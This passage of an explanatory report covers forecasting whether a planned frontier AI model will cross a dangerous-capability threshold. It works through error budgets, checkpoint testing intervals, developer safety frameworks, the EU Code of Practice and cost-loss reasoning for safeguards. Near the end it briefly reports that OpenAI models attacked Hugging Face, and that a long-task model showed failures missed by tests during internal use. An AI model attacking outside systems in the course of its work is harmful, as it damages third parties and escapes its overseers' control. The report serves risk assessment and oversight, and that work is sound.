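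Developers can also train a forecasting model to produce the interval directly, as Hu and colleagues did for their network with quantile regression. When the network estimates the 90th percentile of a future score, the penalty per point is nine times as large for an estimate that is too low as for one that is too high. This pushes the estimate up until only about a tenth of results exceed it. Hu and colleagues then counted how many results fell inside the intervals and found that their 80% intervals contained 77.6%. Any prediction interval should be tested this way, but a developer that trains one large model a year will take a long time to collect enough results.

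### Holding out the largest proxy

Refitting the same curve doesn't show whether it is the right kind of curve. In the example, a simpler curve without the irreducible loss would forecast a loss of about 1.78, which corresponds to a score of about 90%. The choice of curve determines whether the forecast is above or below the threshold.

The developer can test a curve by leaving out the largest proxy, fitting the curve to the others and comparing its prediction with the measured loss. When fitted to the two smaller proxies, the simpler curve predicts a loss of 2.13 for the third, but the measured loss is 2.19. Noise of 0.007 is very unlikely to explain a miss of 0.06, which is good reason to reject this curve. The developer can't test the three-parameter curve this way, because two points don't determine three unknowns. A fourth run at 10¹⁹ FLOP would make the test possible and add less than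 0.1% to the compute used for the ladder.

A close fit to the known results can't replace this test. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted their hinted laws to all the models in each family at once, the average error was only 3.1 percentage points with masking and 3.3 with truncation. But when they fitted the same laws only to small Delphi models, their forecasts for much larger models were far too low with masking and far too high with truncation. The test should also extrapolate as far as the real forecast. In the example, hiding the largest proxy tests extrapolation over a tenfold increase in compute, but the planned model uses 100 times as much compute as that proxy.

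Often no single curve is best. Hu and colleagues compared the ordinary sigmoid with a more flexible curve that lets the trend bend. The sigmoid had the smaller error on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions (5.0 points against 6.5), but the flexible curve did better on HellaSwag (2.9 against 4.0). If several curves pass the test, the developer should give each some weight instead of choosing one.

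### The calculation on the logit scale

The developer can now combine its sources of error. It should do this on the logit scale, where an error of the same size in either direction can't take a score below 0% or above 100%. The 65% forecast is 0.60 on this scale and the 85% threshold is 1.73. If the errors follow a bell curve, then

$$P(\text{crossing}) = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{T-\mu}{s}\right)$$

*T* is the threshold, μ is the expected result and *s* is the standard deviation, all on the logit scale. Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its center.

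If *s* includes only fit error, it is 0.4. The threshold is then about 2.8 standard deviations above the forecast, and the chance of crossing it is about 0.2%. The 95% prediction interval runs from 45% to 80%, entirely below the threshold, so crossing it seems very unlikely.

Next the developer adds a standard deviation of 0.8 for differences between the proxies and the planned model, and 0.6 for gaps in the proxies' evaluations. If the three errors are independent, their squares add:

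$$s=\sqrt{0.4^2+0.8^2+0.6^2}\approx 1.08$$

The chance of crossing rises to about 15%, and the 95% interval now runs from 18% to 94%. The forecast itself hasn't changed.

Better data, longer post-training and stronger elicitation mostly raise the result, but the developer has so far assumed that the two gaps are as likely to lower it as to raise it. If the developer instead expects model differences to add 0.5 to the logit and evaluation gaps to add 0.4, the expected logit is 1.50, or a score of 82%, and the chance of crossing the threshold is about 41%.

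These inputs are invented, but they are comparable in size to the effects in earlier examples. In those examples, a threefold gain in training efficiency added 0.4 to the logit, and a sixtyfold gain added 1.1. Better prompts and tools, which doubled the largest proxy's score, added about 0.85.

The errors may not be independent. For instance, if the planned model turns out to be unusually good at using tools, it will differ from the proxies in that respect, and the lack of tools in the proxies' evaluations will also matter more. Errors that tend to go in the same direction offset each other less often. If they are fully correlated, their standard deviations add directly, giving 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.8, and the chance of crossing without any expected shift is about 26%, compared with 15% if they are independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, it is about 22%.

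| Errors included | Expected logit | Standard deviation | Chance of reaching 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit only | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.2% |
| Fit and both gaps, independent | 0.60 | 1.08 | 15% |
| Fit and both gaps, fully correlated | 0.60 | 1.80 | 26% |
| Fit and both gaps, independent, with upward shifts | 1.50 | 1.08 | 41% |
| Fit and both gaps, fully correlated, with upward shifts | 1.50 | 1.80 | 45% |

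The smallest figure in the table is the least reliable because it depends on the far tail of the bell curve, where errors become extremely rare. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has heavier tails, and using it at the same scale would raise the 0.2% to about 3% but the 15% only to about 18%. A second plausible curve would make an even larger difference. If the simpler curve had passed the hold-out test and the developer had given it a weight of 10%, the chance of crossing from fit error alone would have been about 9%. A developer should therefore distrust any very small probability from a single fitted curve.

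### Where the inputs can come from

The best source is the developer's own record of past forecasts and results, with each miss converted to the logit scale. Few developers have published such a record, but a public survey gives an idea of what one would look like. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, compares 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025 with the best scores that models actually reached. Four of the benchmarks have scores between 0% and 100%:

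| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Miss on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |

The average miss is +0.27 and the standard deviation is 0.68. In the example, these would give about a 10% chance of crossing the threshold. Four results are far too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and the survey was about the best model from any developer, not one planned model. But these misses already include the effects of new recipes and better elicitation, so a developer that based its spread on such misses would count those effects twice if it also added its separate allowances for the two gaps.

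If two forecasting methods differ by 1.0 on the logit scale, at least one must be wrong by 0.5 or more. Agreement between methods is less informative, because methods that use the same proxies share any flaws in the proxies' evaluations. Past accuracy also matters. In van Adrichem and colleagues' comparison, the standard scaling law had a median error of 21 points. A result that far above the 65% forecast would cross the threshold.

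Some inputs must come from expert judgment, particularly the effect of a training method that no proxy has used. People find it hard to think in logits, so the developer can ask for a range of scores. Suppose an expert is 80% sure that, with all the planned changes to the recipe, the model would score between 52% and 89%. On the logit scale, this is a shift of −0.5 to +1.5. An 80% interval of a bell curve is about 2.56 standard deviations wide, so the answer implies an expected shift of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the figures used for model differences in the example.

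Experts can also estimate how crossing a threshold would change the risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. Such estimates help a developer decide where to set the threshold, but they don't predict whether its planned model will reach it.

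### How accurate experts have been

Experts have often underestimated AI progress. A 2022 forecasting tournament included 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts gave probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that models later achieved on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks, while the superforecasters gave 9%, 7% and 20%. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. The same forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply cautious about all technology.

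The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made a similar forecasting error in late 2025, when the institute asked it about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecast for the best score as 14% in 2026, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

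The experts were asked to forecast the score and got it wrong, but their forecast may not have been far off as an estimate of the model's underlying ability. The benchmark's problems change over time, and a reader commented under the post that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves five of 15 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

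In 2025, respondents to the survey that Epoch AI analyzed forecast most benchmarks much better, but they underestimated Cybench by 20 points. Epoch AI suggests this was because some gave little attention to the existing trend and many expected developers to withhold high scores on a hacking test to avoid more scrutiny.

The forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings, which is close to the question a developer faces about a capability threshold. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), is 0.26 for these three forecasts. Lower is better, and someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The forecasters'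 accuracy on benchmarks didn't carry over to the ratings, but three related questions are weak evidence of their skill, and OpenAI's rating decisions don't depend only on capability.

Experts can also overestimate how much a model will help people in practice. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the trial of novices in a biology laboratory. Most expected language models to help more than they did. They also overestimated how well people would do without one. The median forecast was that 12% of the group with only the internet would complete the core tasks, but 7% did. Correcting every expert forecast upward would have made these less accurate.

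Experts seem most useful for adjusting a trend rather than replacing it. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters beat neither a simple extrapolation nor the assumption that nothing would change. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and weak evidence suggested it beat the no-change assumption, but it didn't beat extrapolation. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favors simple rules, so the result may not hold for a developer with a completely new training method. For a planned model of a familiar kind, the developer should start from the fitted curve and use the median of several experts' judgments for whatever the curve leaves out.

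### False precision

A skeptic could object that the calculation makes guesses look like measurements. In the example, the probability rose from 0.2% to 41% with no new test results, because the developer added a few numbers that it largely had to guess. Managers who see "15%" may not ask where it came from. Someone who wanted to go ahead could also reduce the spreads slightly until the probability was acceptable. MIRI's concern that capability assessments can be too uncertain to guide action applies fairly strongly here.

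A developer that refuses to state a probability still has to decide whether to train the model and which safeguards to prepare. If it goes ahead with the existing safeguards, it is implicitly assuming that the chance of crossing the threshold is low. Unless someone writes that probability down, colleagues can't question its inputs or compare it with the result. A manager could still choose smaller spreads to get a lower probability, but there would be a record of that choice.

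Written forecasts also let people correct themselves. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence registered predictions about AI in December 2024 and scored them after the end of 2025. The predictions were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, contrary to a common belief that people overestimate revenue rather than benchmarks.

Recording a forecast as a number can also reveal a mistake in the forecast itself. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* checks the claims of a published scenario of rapid AI progress. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown on the scenario's graph, but the graph contained an error, and growth was 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' actual model. If the scenario had predicted fast progress only in words, nobody could have told whether the forecast was wrong or had just been drawn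 incorrectly.

If the developer records only the probability of crossing the threshold, it will take many models to check how good its forecasts are. Suppose one forecaster had said 15% and another 41%. If the planned model crosses the threshold, the result favors the second forecaster by a factor of less than three. If it doesn't, the result favors the first by a factor of about 1.5. Either way, one model is too little evidence to tell which forecaster was better. The developer learns more by recording the whole interval. For example, a score of 88% would be far outside the interval based on fit error alone, which ended at 80%, but inside the wider one, which ended at 94%. The developer would learn still more by recording intervals for 20 benchmarks, although errors on different benchmarks for the same model tend to go in the same direction.

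On balance, the case for stating a probability is stronger, provided that the developer publishes the inputs with it and doesn't rely on small differences. A rule that treated 14% as safe and 16% as dangerous would be arbitrary, since a slight change to any of the guessed spreads could reverse the verdict. The difference between 0.2% and 15% is much more robust. Even if the developer halved its allowances for both gaps and expected no upward shift, the chance of crossing would be about 4%, almost 20 times the 0.2% from fit error alone.

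## When uncertainty calls for more frequent measurement

After allowing for both gaps, the developer in the invented example puts the chance of crossing the threshold between 15% and 45%, depending on its assumptions. More work on the curves won't narrow that range much, but testing the planned model during training will. NIST suggests such testing as one of two responses to an uncertain forecast. How often to test depends on how fast the model could improve and how much warning the developer wants.

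### What a checkpoint adds

Before training, the developer has to extrapolate from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, a factor of 100. The factor drops to 8 from a checkpoint saved an eighth of the way through the run, and to 2 from one saved halfway. The two curves that fitted the proxies, with irreducible losses of 1.7 and 1.5, give predictions of the final loss that differ by about 0.04. Once the developer has measured the loss at the one-eighth point, it needs the curves only to predict the remaining decrease in loss, and those predictions differ by 0.02. From the halfway point, they differ by less than 0.01.

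A checkpoint also has the planned model's own architecture and training data, so the developer no longer has to guess how much any differences from the proxies in architecture and data affect the results. That guess was part of the largest error in the developer's calculation.

However, a checkpoint usually looks weaker than a finished model trained with the same compute. Developers typically lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, and the loss falls faster when they do. To correct for this, a developer can copy the checkpoint, train the copy briefly with a falling learning rate, and test the copy.

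The lack of post-training is harder to correct for. A model without post-training may fail a hacking exercise because it doesn't follow the instructions or use the tools properly. Some methods for weak proxies also help here, such as sampling many answers or scoring expert solutions. Fine-tuning a copy on a small set of instructions and tool-use examples is probably the most informative. None of these methods reproduces the gains from a long run of reinforcement learning, such as those between GPT-4o and o3.

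A high score from an early checkpoint is therefore good evidence that the finished model will have the ability, but a low score is weak evidence that it won't. Even for models that are ready for release, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use.

Frequent testing also can't correct flaws in the test itself. Suppose the checkpoints confirmed the 65% forecast and removed both the fit error and the uncertainty about model differences. The evaluation gaps would still leave a 3% chance that the model's real ability was above the threshold, or 11% if the developer expected those gaps to add 0.4 to the logit.

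### How far apart the tests can be

A developer that waits for a test score to reach the capability threshold will act too late, because the model may have crossed it at any time since the previous test. The developer should therefore act at a lower score, called the alert level. The gap between the alert level and the capability threshold is the safety buffer.

Let *T* be the threshold and *B* the buffer, both on the logit scale, so the alert level is *T* − *B*. Let *g* be the fastest plausible growth in the logit per doubling of effective compute, and *d* the number of doublings between tests. In the worst case, the model scores just below the alert level at one test and then improves as fast as it plausibly can. By the next test it will have reached almost *T* − *B* + *gd*. To keep that from exceeding *T*, the developer needs

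$$g\,d \le B, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \le \frac{B}{g}$$

Effective compute can then grow by at most a factor of 2^(*B*/*g*) between tests. Within a single run the recipe stays the same, so the same factor applies to FLOP.

In the example, the threshold is a score of 85%, or 1.73 on the logit scale. With a buffer of 1.2, the alert level is 0.53, or 63%. The planned model's forecast score is 65%, so the developer should expect the model to reach the alert level even if the forecast is exactly right.

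The forecast implies that the logit will rise by 2.5 over the 6.6 doublings of compute between the largest proxy and the planned model, or about 0.4 per doubling. But the proxies improved faster, by 0.9 per doubling between the first and second and 0.6 between the second and third, so growth of 0.8 per doubling is quite possible. The test counts in the table start from the largest proxy, which used 1% of the planned compute.

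| Fastest plausible growth per doubling | Longest interval | Tests, as a share of planned compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 doublings (8 times the compute) | 8%, 64%, 100% |
| 0.8 | 1.5 doublings (2.8 times the compute) | 3%, 8%, 23%, 64%, 100% |

Doubling the plausible growth rate halves the number of compute doublings between tests, which reduces the compute multiple from one test to the next from 8 to 2.8. Most of the extra tests come early. If the run takes 100 days on the same hardware throughout, the faster schedule has three tests in the first 23 days and then none for about 41 days.

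The early tests are also the least useful, because the model is still far below the threshold. The developer can save some of them by basing each interval on the latest score *x*:

$$d \le \frac{T - x}{g}$$

The largest proxy's logit is −1.9, which is 3.6 below the threshold. If the developer expects model differences and evaluation gaps to add 0.9 in total, the remaining distance is 2.7. At a growth rate of 0.8 per doubling, covering that distance takes 3.4 doublings, so the first test can wait until about a tenth of the way through the run. As the scores approach the alert level, the intervals between tests shrink back toward 1.5 doublings.

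The weak point of the rule is *g*, because an ability that appears suddenly could grow faster than anything in the ladder. Anthropic (2026) reports this difficulty on its policy page. Its first safety policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. Using that buffer requires knowing how much a test score would change over the increase. In a review published in October 2024, the company admitted that its techniques couldn't predict this with confidence, so in one domain it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might later need numerical predictions.

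### The intervals that developers have chosen

Early policies set testing intervals by compute and by time. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models "every 6x in effective compute" and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Accounts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's first policies, which were both published in 2023, usually give intervals of 4 times and 2 times effective compute, respectively. Those two figures are less certain than Google DeepMind's, which comes from the framework itself.

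Under the spacing rule, all three intervals would be short enough for the example's buffer of 1.2 if the logit grew by 0.4 per doubling of compute. If it grew by 0.8, a twofold increase in compute would add 0.8, a fourfold increase 1.6 and a sixfold increase about 2.1, so only the twofold interval would be safe. A company could still justify a sixfold interval by choosing a larger buffer. The compute multiple is therefore hard to judge unless the company also gives its buffer and the growth rate it expects.

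The companies' more recent policies rely much less on compute.

| Developer | Early interval | More recent policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three months, and reportedly 4 times effective compute | July 2026: a report on risks every three to six months, with extra analysis for much more capable models |
| OpenAI | Reportedly 2 times effective compute | April 2025: tests before each covered deployment, and at a checkpoint during development if forecasts justify it |
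| Google DeepMind | 6 times effective compute, and three months of fine-tuning progress | April 2026: full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, and smaller checks after later post-training runs |

The interval in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now applies to publication. The company issues Risk Reports on a regular schedule instead of with each new model. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model it is using internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. This schedule does not determine how often a company tests its checkpoints.

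An illustration in the same policy helps convert compute into time. If developers increase training compute threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, the example's eightfold interval would last about 11 months and the 2.8-fold interval about six. If progress doubled in speed, which Anthropic takes to mean an 81-fold increase in a year, the intervals would last about six months and three months. Testing every six months would then be roughly enough for the eightfold interval but far too rare for the 2.8-fold one.

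Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to stating the spacing rule. Under the framework, evaluators set alert thresholds meant to warn them that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress is so fast that the safety buffer is no longer adequate, the company "may" test more frequently (a smaller *d*) or adjust the alert thresholds (a larger *B*), which are the two ways to satisfy the rule. But the company doesn't have to do either, and the framework's account of risk assessment gives no numbers for the growth rate or the buffer.

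OpenAI's policy is the only one of the three that explicitly makes a forecast a reason to test a model during development. If its forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI applies the framework to a suitable checkpoint. This matters most for capabilities that OpenAI classes as Critical, because they require safeguards during development and a test just before release would come too late. However, a forecast that is too low would prevent the test that could correct it, so the decision should depend on the upper end of the prediction interval, not the central forecast.

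OpenAI may have changed these rules since. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company announced in August 2026 that the framework no longer suited the systems it was building.

### Trigger points in the EU Code of Practice

In the European Union, a developer can choose its own intervals but may have to justify them. Developers can voluntarily use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to the most advanced models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". Companies that sign it recognize that evaluation is part of assessing a model's risks throughout its lifecycle.

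The *Safety & Security Chapter*, whose official text the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, requires each company's safety framework to describe and justify the trigger points at which the company will run additional, lighter tests (Measure 1.1(1)). Under Measure 1.2, the company can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computation per answer, or affordances, such as the tools a model can use. The lighter tests may be automated and don't have to meet the Code's full standards for model evaluation.

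Companies must also monitor models after release and take account of serious incidents. If the tests, monitoring or incidents raise concerns, the company broadens or deepens its assessment, or carries out a full one. In a full assessment, it identifies the systemic risks, analyzes each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. It must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market, whatever the lighter tests have found.

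This list of triggers suits the problem better than compute alone because it covers ways a model can become more dangerous without further training. For example, a company could rerun the tests before giving an existing model new tools or allowing it ten times as much computation per answer.

The Code doesn't set a maximum interval, so a lot depends on what the EU's AI Office accepts as a justification. A good justification would give the buffer and the fastest plausible growth rate. The company should already have some basis for the growth rate, since Measure 1.1 also requires it to estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing ones. It can give this estimate as a range or a probability distribution, but must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Testing every six months would be inconsistent with the company's own estimate if it thinks it could reach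 the next tier in four.

Outsiders may not be able to check this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the framework the company wrote under the Code. Its account of risk analysis says that assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" but names no trigger points. The version OpenAI gave to the AI Office may name them.

### A large gain in three months

Cybersecurity is a hard case for any fixed measurement interval because capabilities can change sharply within months. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) reported results on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

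On the logit scale, that is a rise of about 2.1 in three months, nearly twice the buffer in the example. At a steady pace, the score would have risen by the full buffer in about seven weeks. A developer with a threshold of 60% on this test and the same buffer of 1.2 would have had an alert level of 31%, so it would have judged GPT-5 safe. If it had tested again three months later, the new model would already have been well above the threshold.

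A trigger based on training compute might not have led to any test in the time between the two models. At the example's growth rate of 0.4 per doubling, a gain this large would take about 40 times as much effective compute, and even at 0.8 it would take about six times as much. A fortyfold increase in three months is hard to believe, since effective compute grows ninefold in a year in Anthropic's illustration. Post-training, longer autonomous work and better tools are more likely explanations.

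OpenAI's notice doesn't explain the rise, though. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company linked the recent gains particularly to models' ability to work autonomously for longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, the newer model was also built mainly for coding, which may have helped it with this kind of exercise. The notice doesn't describe the test settings either, so part of the increase could come from stronger elicitation. The growth rates in the example are for a different, invented benchmark. The two scores are still a good reason to doubt triggers based only on compute, but they don't show how much of the gain such a trigger would have missed.

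Using effective compute instead of FLOP to decide when to test wouldn't fully solve the problem. A large gain from post-training would count as a large increase in effective compute, but the developer can only work out that increase by comparing models' performance, so it would have to test the new model before knowing whether a test was due.

A developer can avoid this circularity by giving post-training its own measurement schedule. It could test the model early in the reinforcement-learning run, measure how much the score rises per unit of reinforcement-learning compute, and apply the spacing rule to that rate. Google DeepMind's checks come after a post-training run has finished, so a single run with large gains could use up the whole buffer before the first check.

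OpenAI responded to the rise by planning and evaluating as though every new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. With this approach, the company no longer had to predict which release would cross the threshold. The approach is sensible when models can improve by more than the buffer in one generation, but it requires testing every model thoroughly.

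### What frequent testing costs

Thorough tests take skilled people a lot of time, and a tight schedule can make the tests worse. Anthropic's first policy allowed three months between evaluations. In its 2024 review, the company reported finishing its latest round three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. Even with the extra days, some tests left out basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

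Anthropic was right that test quality matters. In the example, a less thorough test that omits the better prompts and tools underestimates the model's logit by about 0.85, leaving only 0.35 of the 1.2 buffer. If the logit grows by 0.4 per doubling, the developer would have to run this test every 0.9 doublings to get the same protection as a thorough test every three. A longer interval can therefore be worthwhile if it makes the tests much better, but Anthropic hasn't shown that its tests improved enough to justify doubling the interval.

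The developer can also combine the two kinds of test. It would run the lighter one often, with the alert level lowered by 0.85 in log-odds (from 63% to 42%), and follow any result above that level with a thorough test. The EU Code's lighter tests could work the same way. The developer should set the size of the adjustment by running both tests on the same checkpoint. It should repeat the comparison as the model improves, because some elicitation techniques only help more capable models, so the gap between the two tests may widen during the run.

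The tests themselves can be expensive too. At the price per attempt that van Adrichem and colleagues estimated for the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range, 100 attempts at each of five checkpoints would cost $1.5 million to $2.5 million. A company training a frontier model can afford that, but it covers only one test of one kind of danger.

Delay is often the larger problem, because the model keeps improving if training continues while evaluators work. In a 100-day run, a two-week test of the checkpoint from day 64 would finish on day 78, after another 0.3 doublings. At the faster growth rate, the model would use about a fifth of the buffer in that time. The same test started on day 8 would finish on day 22, after almost 1.5 doublings, so the model could use nearly the whole buffer before the result arrived. The developer can use quick tests early in the run, when the model is far below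 the threshold, and save the thorough ones for later. If an early quick test gives a surprisingly high score, the developer should pause training until it has a reliable answer.

In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its upcoming model Astra had done so well in preliminary tests that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that these results, together with the attack on Hugging Face by other OpenAI models, led the company to strengthen its safeguards across all stages of training. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Many other research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity also had to wait until they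 met a stricter security standard. OpenAI learned of the possible risk before release, but it still had to stop work because the protections it wanted weren't ready.

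## When uncertainty calls for stronger safeguards

If OpenAI had built the stricter protections months earlier, it might not have had to stop work on Astra, but it would have paid for them before knowing whether the model needed them. Any developer with an uncertain forecast has to choose between building protections early and waiting, and a rule from decision theory shows what that choice depends on.

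### Comparing the cost with the harm

Let *p* be the probability that the planned model will cross the capability threshold, *C* the cost of preparing stronger safeguards, and *H* the harm they would avert if it does. Preparing costs *C* whatever happens, while not preparing costs *pH* on average. The developer should therefore prepare when

$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

Meteorologists call *C*/*H* the cost-loss ratio and use it for decisions such as whether to salt a road before a possible frost.

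Suppose that in the invented example the safeguards cost $50 million, including delays, and would avert $1 billion of harm. They are then worth building only if the chance of crossing is above 5%. If the chance is 0.2%, the figure from fit error alone, they avert only $2 million of harm on average and aren't worth building. At 15% they avert $150 million on average, and at 41% they avert $410 million, so in both cases they are worth building. The decision therefore depends on whether the developer allows for model differences and evaluation gaps, and on how large those allowances are. Halving them gives a chance of about 4%, just too low to justify the cost.

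The harm is even harder to estimate than the probability, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to justify the safeguards. At a probability of 15%, the safeguards are worthwhile if the harm they avert is at least seven times their cost. The harm would need to be only about 2.4 times the cost at 41%, but 500 times at 0.2%. Even 500 times may be realistic for a harm as large as an epidemic.

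*H* is the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if the model crosses the threshold. This is less than the full damage of a catastrophe, because crossing only makes one more likely and safeguards prevent only some of the harm. Biology experts surveyed about epidemics that kill 100,000 people thought certain new AI abilities would raise the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, which adds 1,200 expected deaths a year. If safeguards would prevent half of those deaths and the chance of crossing the threshold is 15%, preparing the safeguards prevents 90 expected deaths a year.

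Even that is too high for a single developer, because the experts were considering language models in general. NIST recommends assessing the risk a model adds beyond what attackers can already do with existing tools. If a competitor's unprotected model offers the same help, one developer's safeguards prevent much less harm.

NIST also suggests comparing the costs and benefits of planned safeguards, though it gives no ratio. It further suggests leaving a larger margin of safety for risks that are more severe or less certain. Both suggestions fit the rule. Greater severity lowers the cost-loss ratio, and greater uncertainty makes crossing the threshold more likely when the central forecast is below it.

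### Whether there is time to test first

A developer that tests before it builds pays for the safeguards only if it needs them. With a 15% chance of crossing, that reduces the average cost from $50 million to $7.5 million plus the price of the test. Waiting is therefore better if the result comes early enough:

$$t_{\text{result}} + t_{\text{build}} \le t_{\text{needed}}$$

Suppose the 100-day training run leads to a release on day 160, and building and red-teaming a filter takes 90 days. Work on the filter has to start by day 70. A two-week test of the checkpoint from day 64 finishes on day 78, eight days too late. A test of the checkpoint from day 23 finishes on day 37, but that checkpoint has had less than a quarter of the training. If that test leaves the chance of crossing the threshold above 5%, the developer should start building the filter by day 70 without waiting for the next result.

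Protection against theft has to be in place earlier, as soon as the weights become dangerous. If the model might cross the threshold by day 64 of training and the new security takes 90 days to install, installation has to begin 26 days before training does. The planned model has no checkpoints then, so the developer can only rely on its forecast from the proxy models.

A company can also postpone the release. If the filter is eight days late, delaying the release until it is ready avoids the harm, and testing first may still be the cheaper plan. But this works only if the company will wait while competitors release new models, and a delay can't recover stolen weights.

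### Measures that are easy to undo

A false alarm costs little if the developer can soon reverse its response. For example, holding back one risky feature for a month might cost $5 million instead of $50 million. If that averted the same harm, the cost-loss ratio would be 0.5%, so the developer should hold the feature back even if the chance of crossing the threshold were only 4%.

| Measure | When it must be ready | How easily the developer can undo it |
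|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Before pretraining | Poorly: the model needs more training to learn what it missed |
| Protecting the weights from theft | Before the weights become dangerous | Partly: rules can be relaxed, but the building work is already paid for |
| Isolating and monitoring training runs | Before the model can act dangerously with tools | Fairly easily, run by run |
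| Limiting risky features to vetted users | At release | Easily, by admitting more users |
| Keeping the weights private | At release | Easily, by publishing them later |

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible step. NIST warns that once weights are widely available, the developer has very few ways to withdraw them or stop people from modifying them. This supports MIRI's preference for providing access through a programming interface when a powerful model's abilities are uncertain.

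According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), in July 2026 the company paused access to a model trained for long tasks after staff saw failures during limited internal use that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

The right safeguards also change as a model moves from training to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how the model will behave. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. Isolation is less useful once customers need the model to work on their own computers, so the company relies more on the model's training and on controls in the product.

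OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute (the computation used to run a model) of the work it covers. If a serious alert goes off and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI applies much the same principle to whole models.

### The "cannot rule out" rule

Under this rule, a developer that can't show a model is below the threshold must act as though the model has crossed it and apply the stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy in 2025 worked this way.

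The developer still has to decide how small the chance of crossing the threshold must be to count as ruled out. Suppose it requires the whole 95% prediction interval to be below the threshold. The interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so the developer would prepare whenever the chance of crossing exceeds 2.5%. In the example, the interval from fit error alone ends at 80%, below the 85% threshold, but the interval that includes both gaps ends at 94%, so crossing isn't ruled out. With halved allowances, the chance of crossing was 4%, which narrowly failed the cost-loss test but would also require safeguards under this rule.

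Requiring stronger safeguards unless a developer can rule a capability out is useful when the developer can't agree on an exact probability. It also gives the company a reason to improve its tests, since better evidence could show that the safeguards aren't needed. But poor tests can't rule anything out. If a model gets nearly every question right on the hardest available benchmark, the developer may have to apply the strictest level of safeguards simply because it has no harder test. Companies should therefore state in advance what result would rule a capability out.

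### Two precautions in biology

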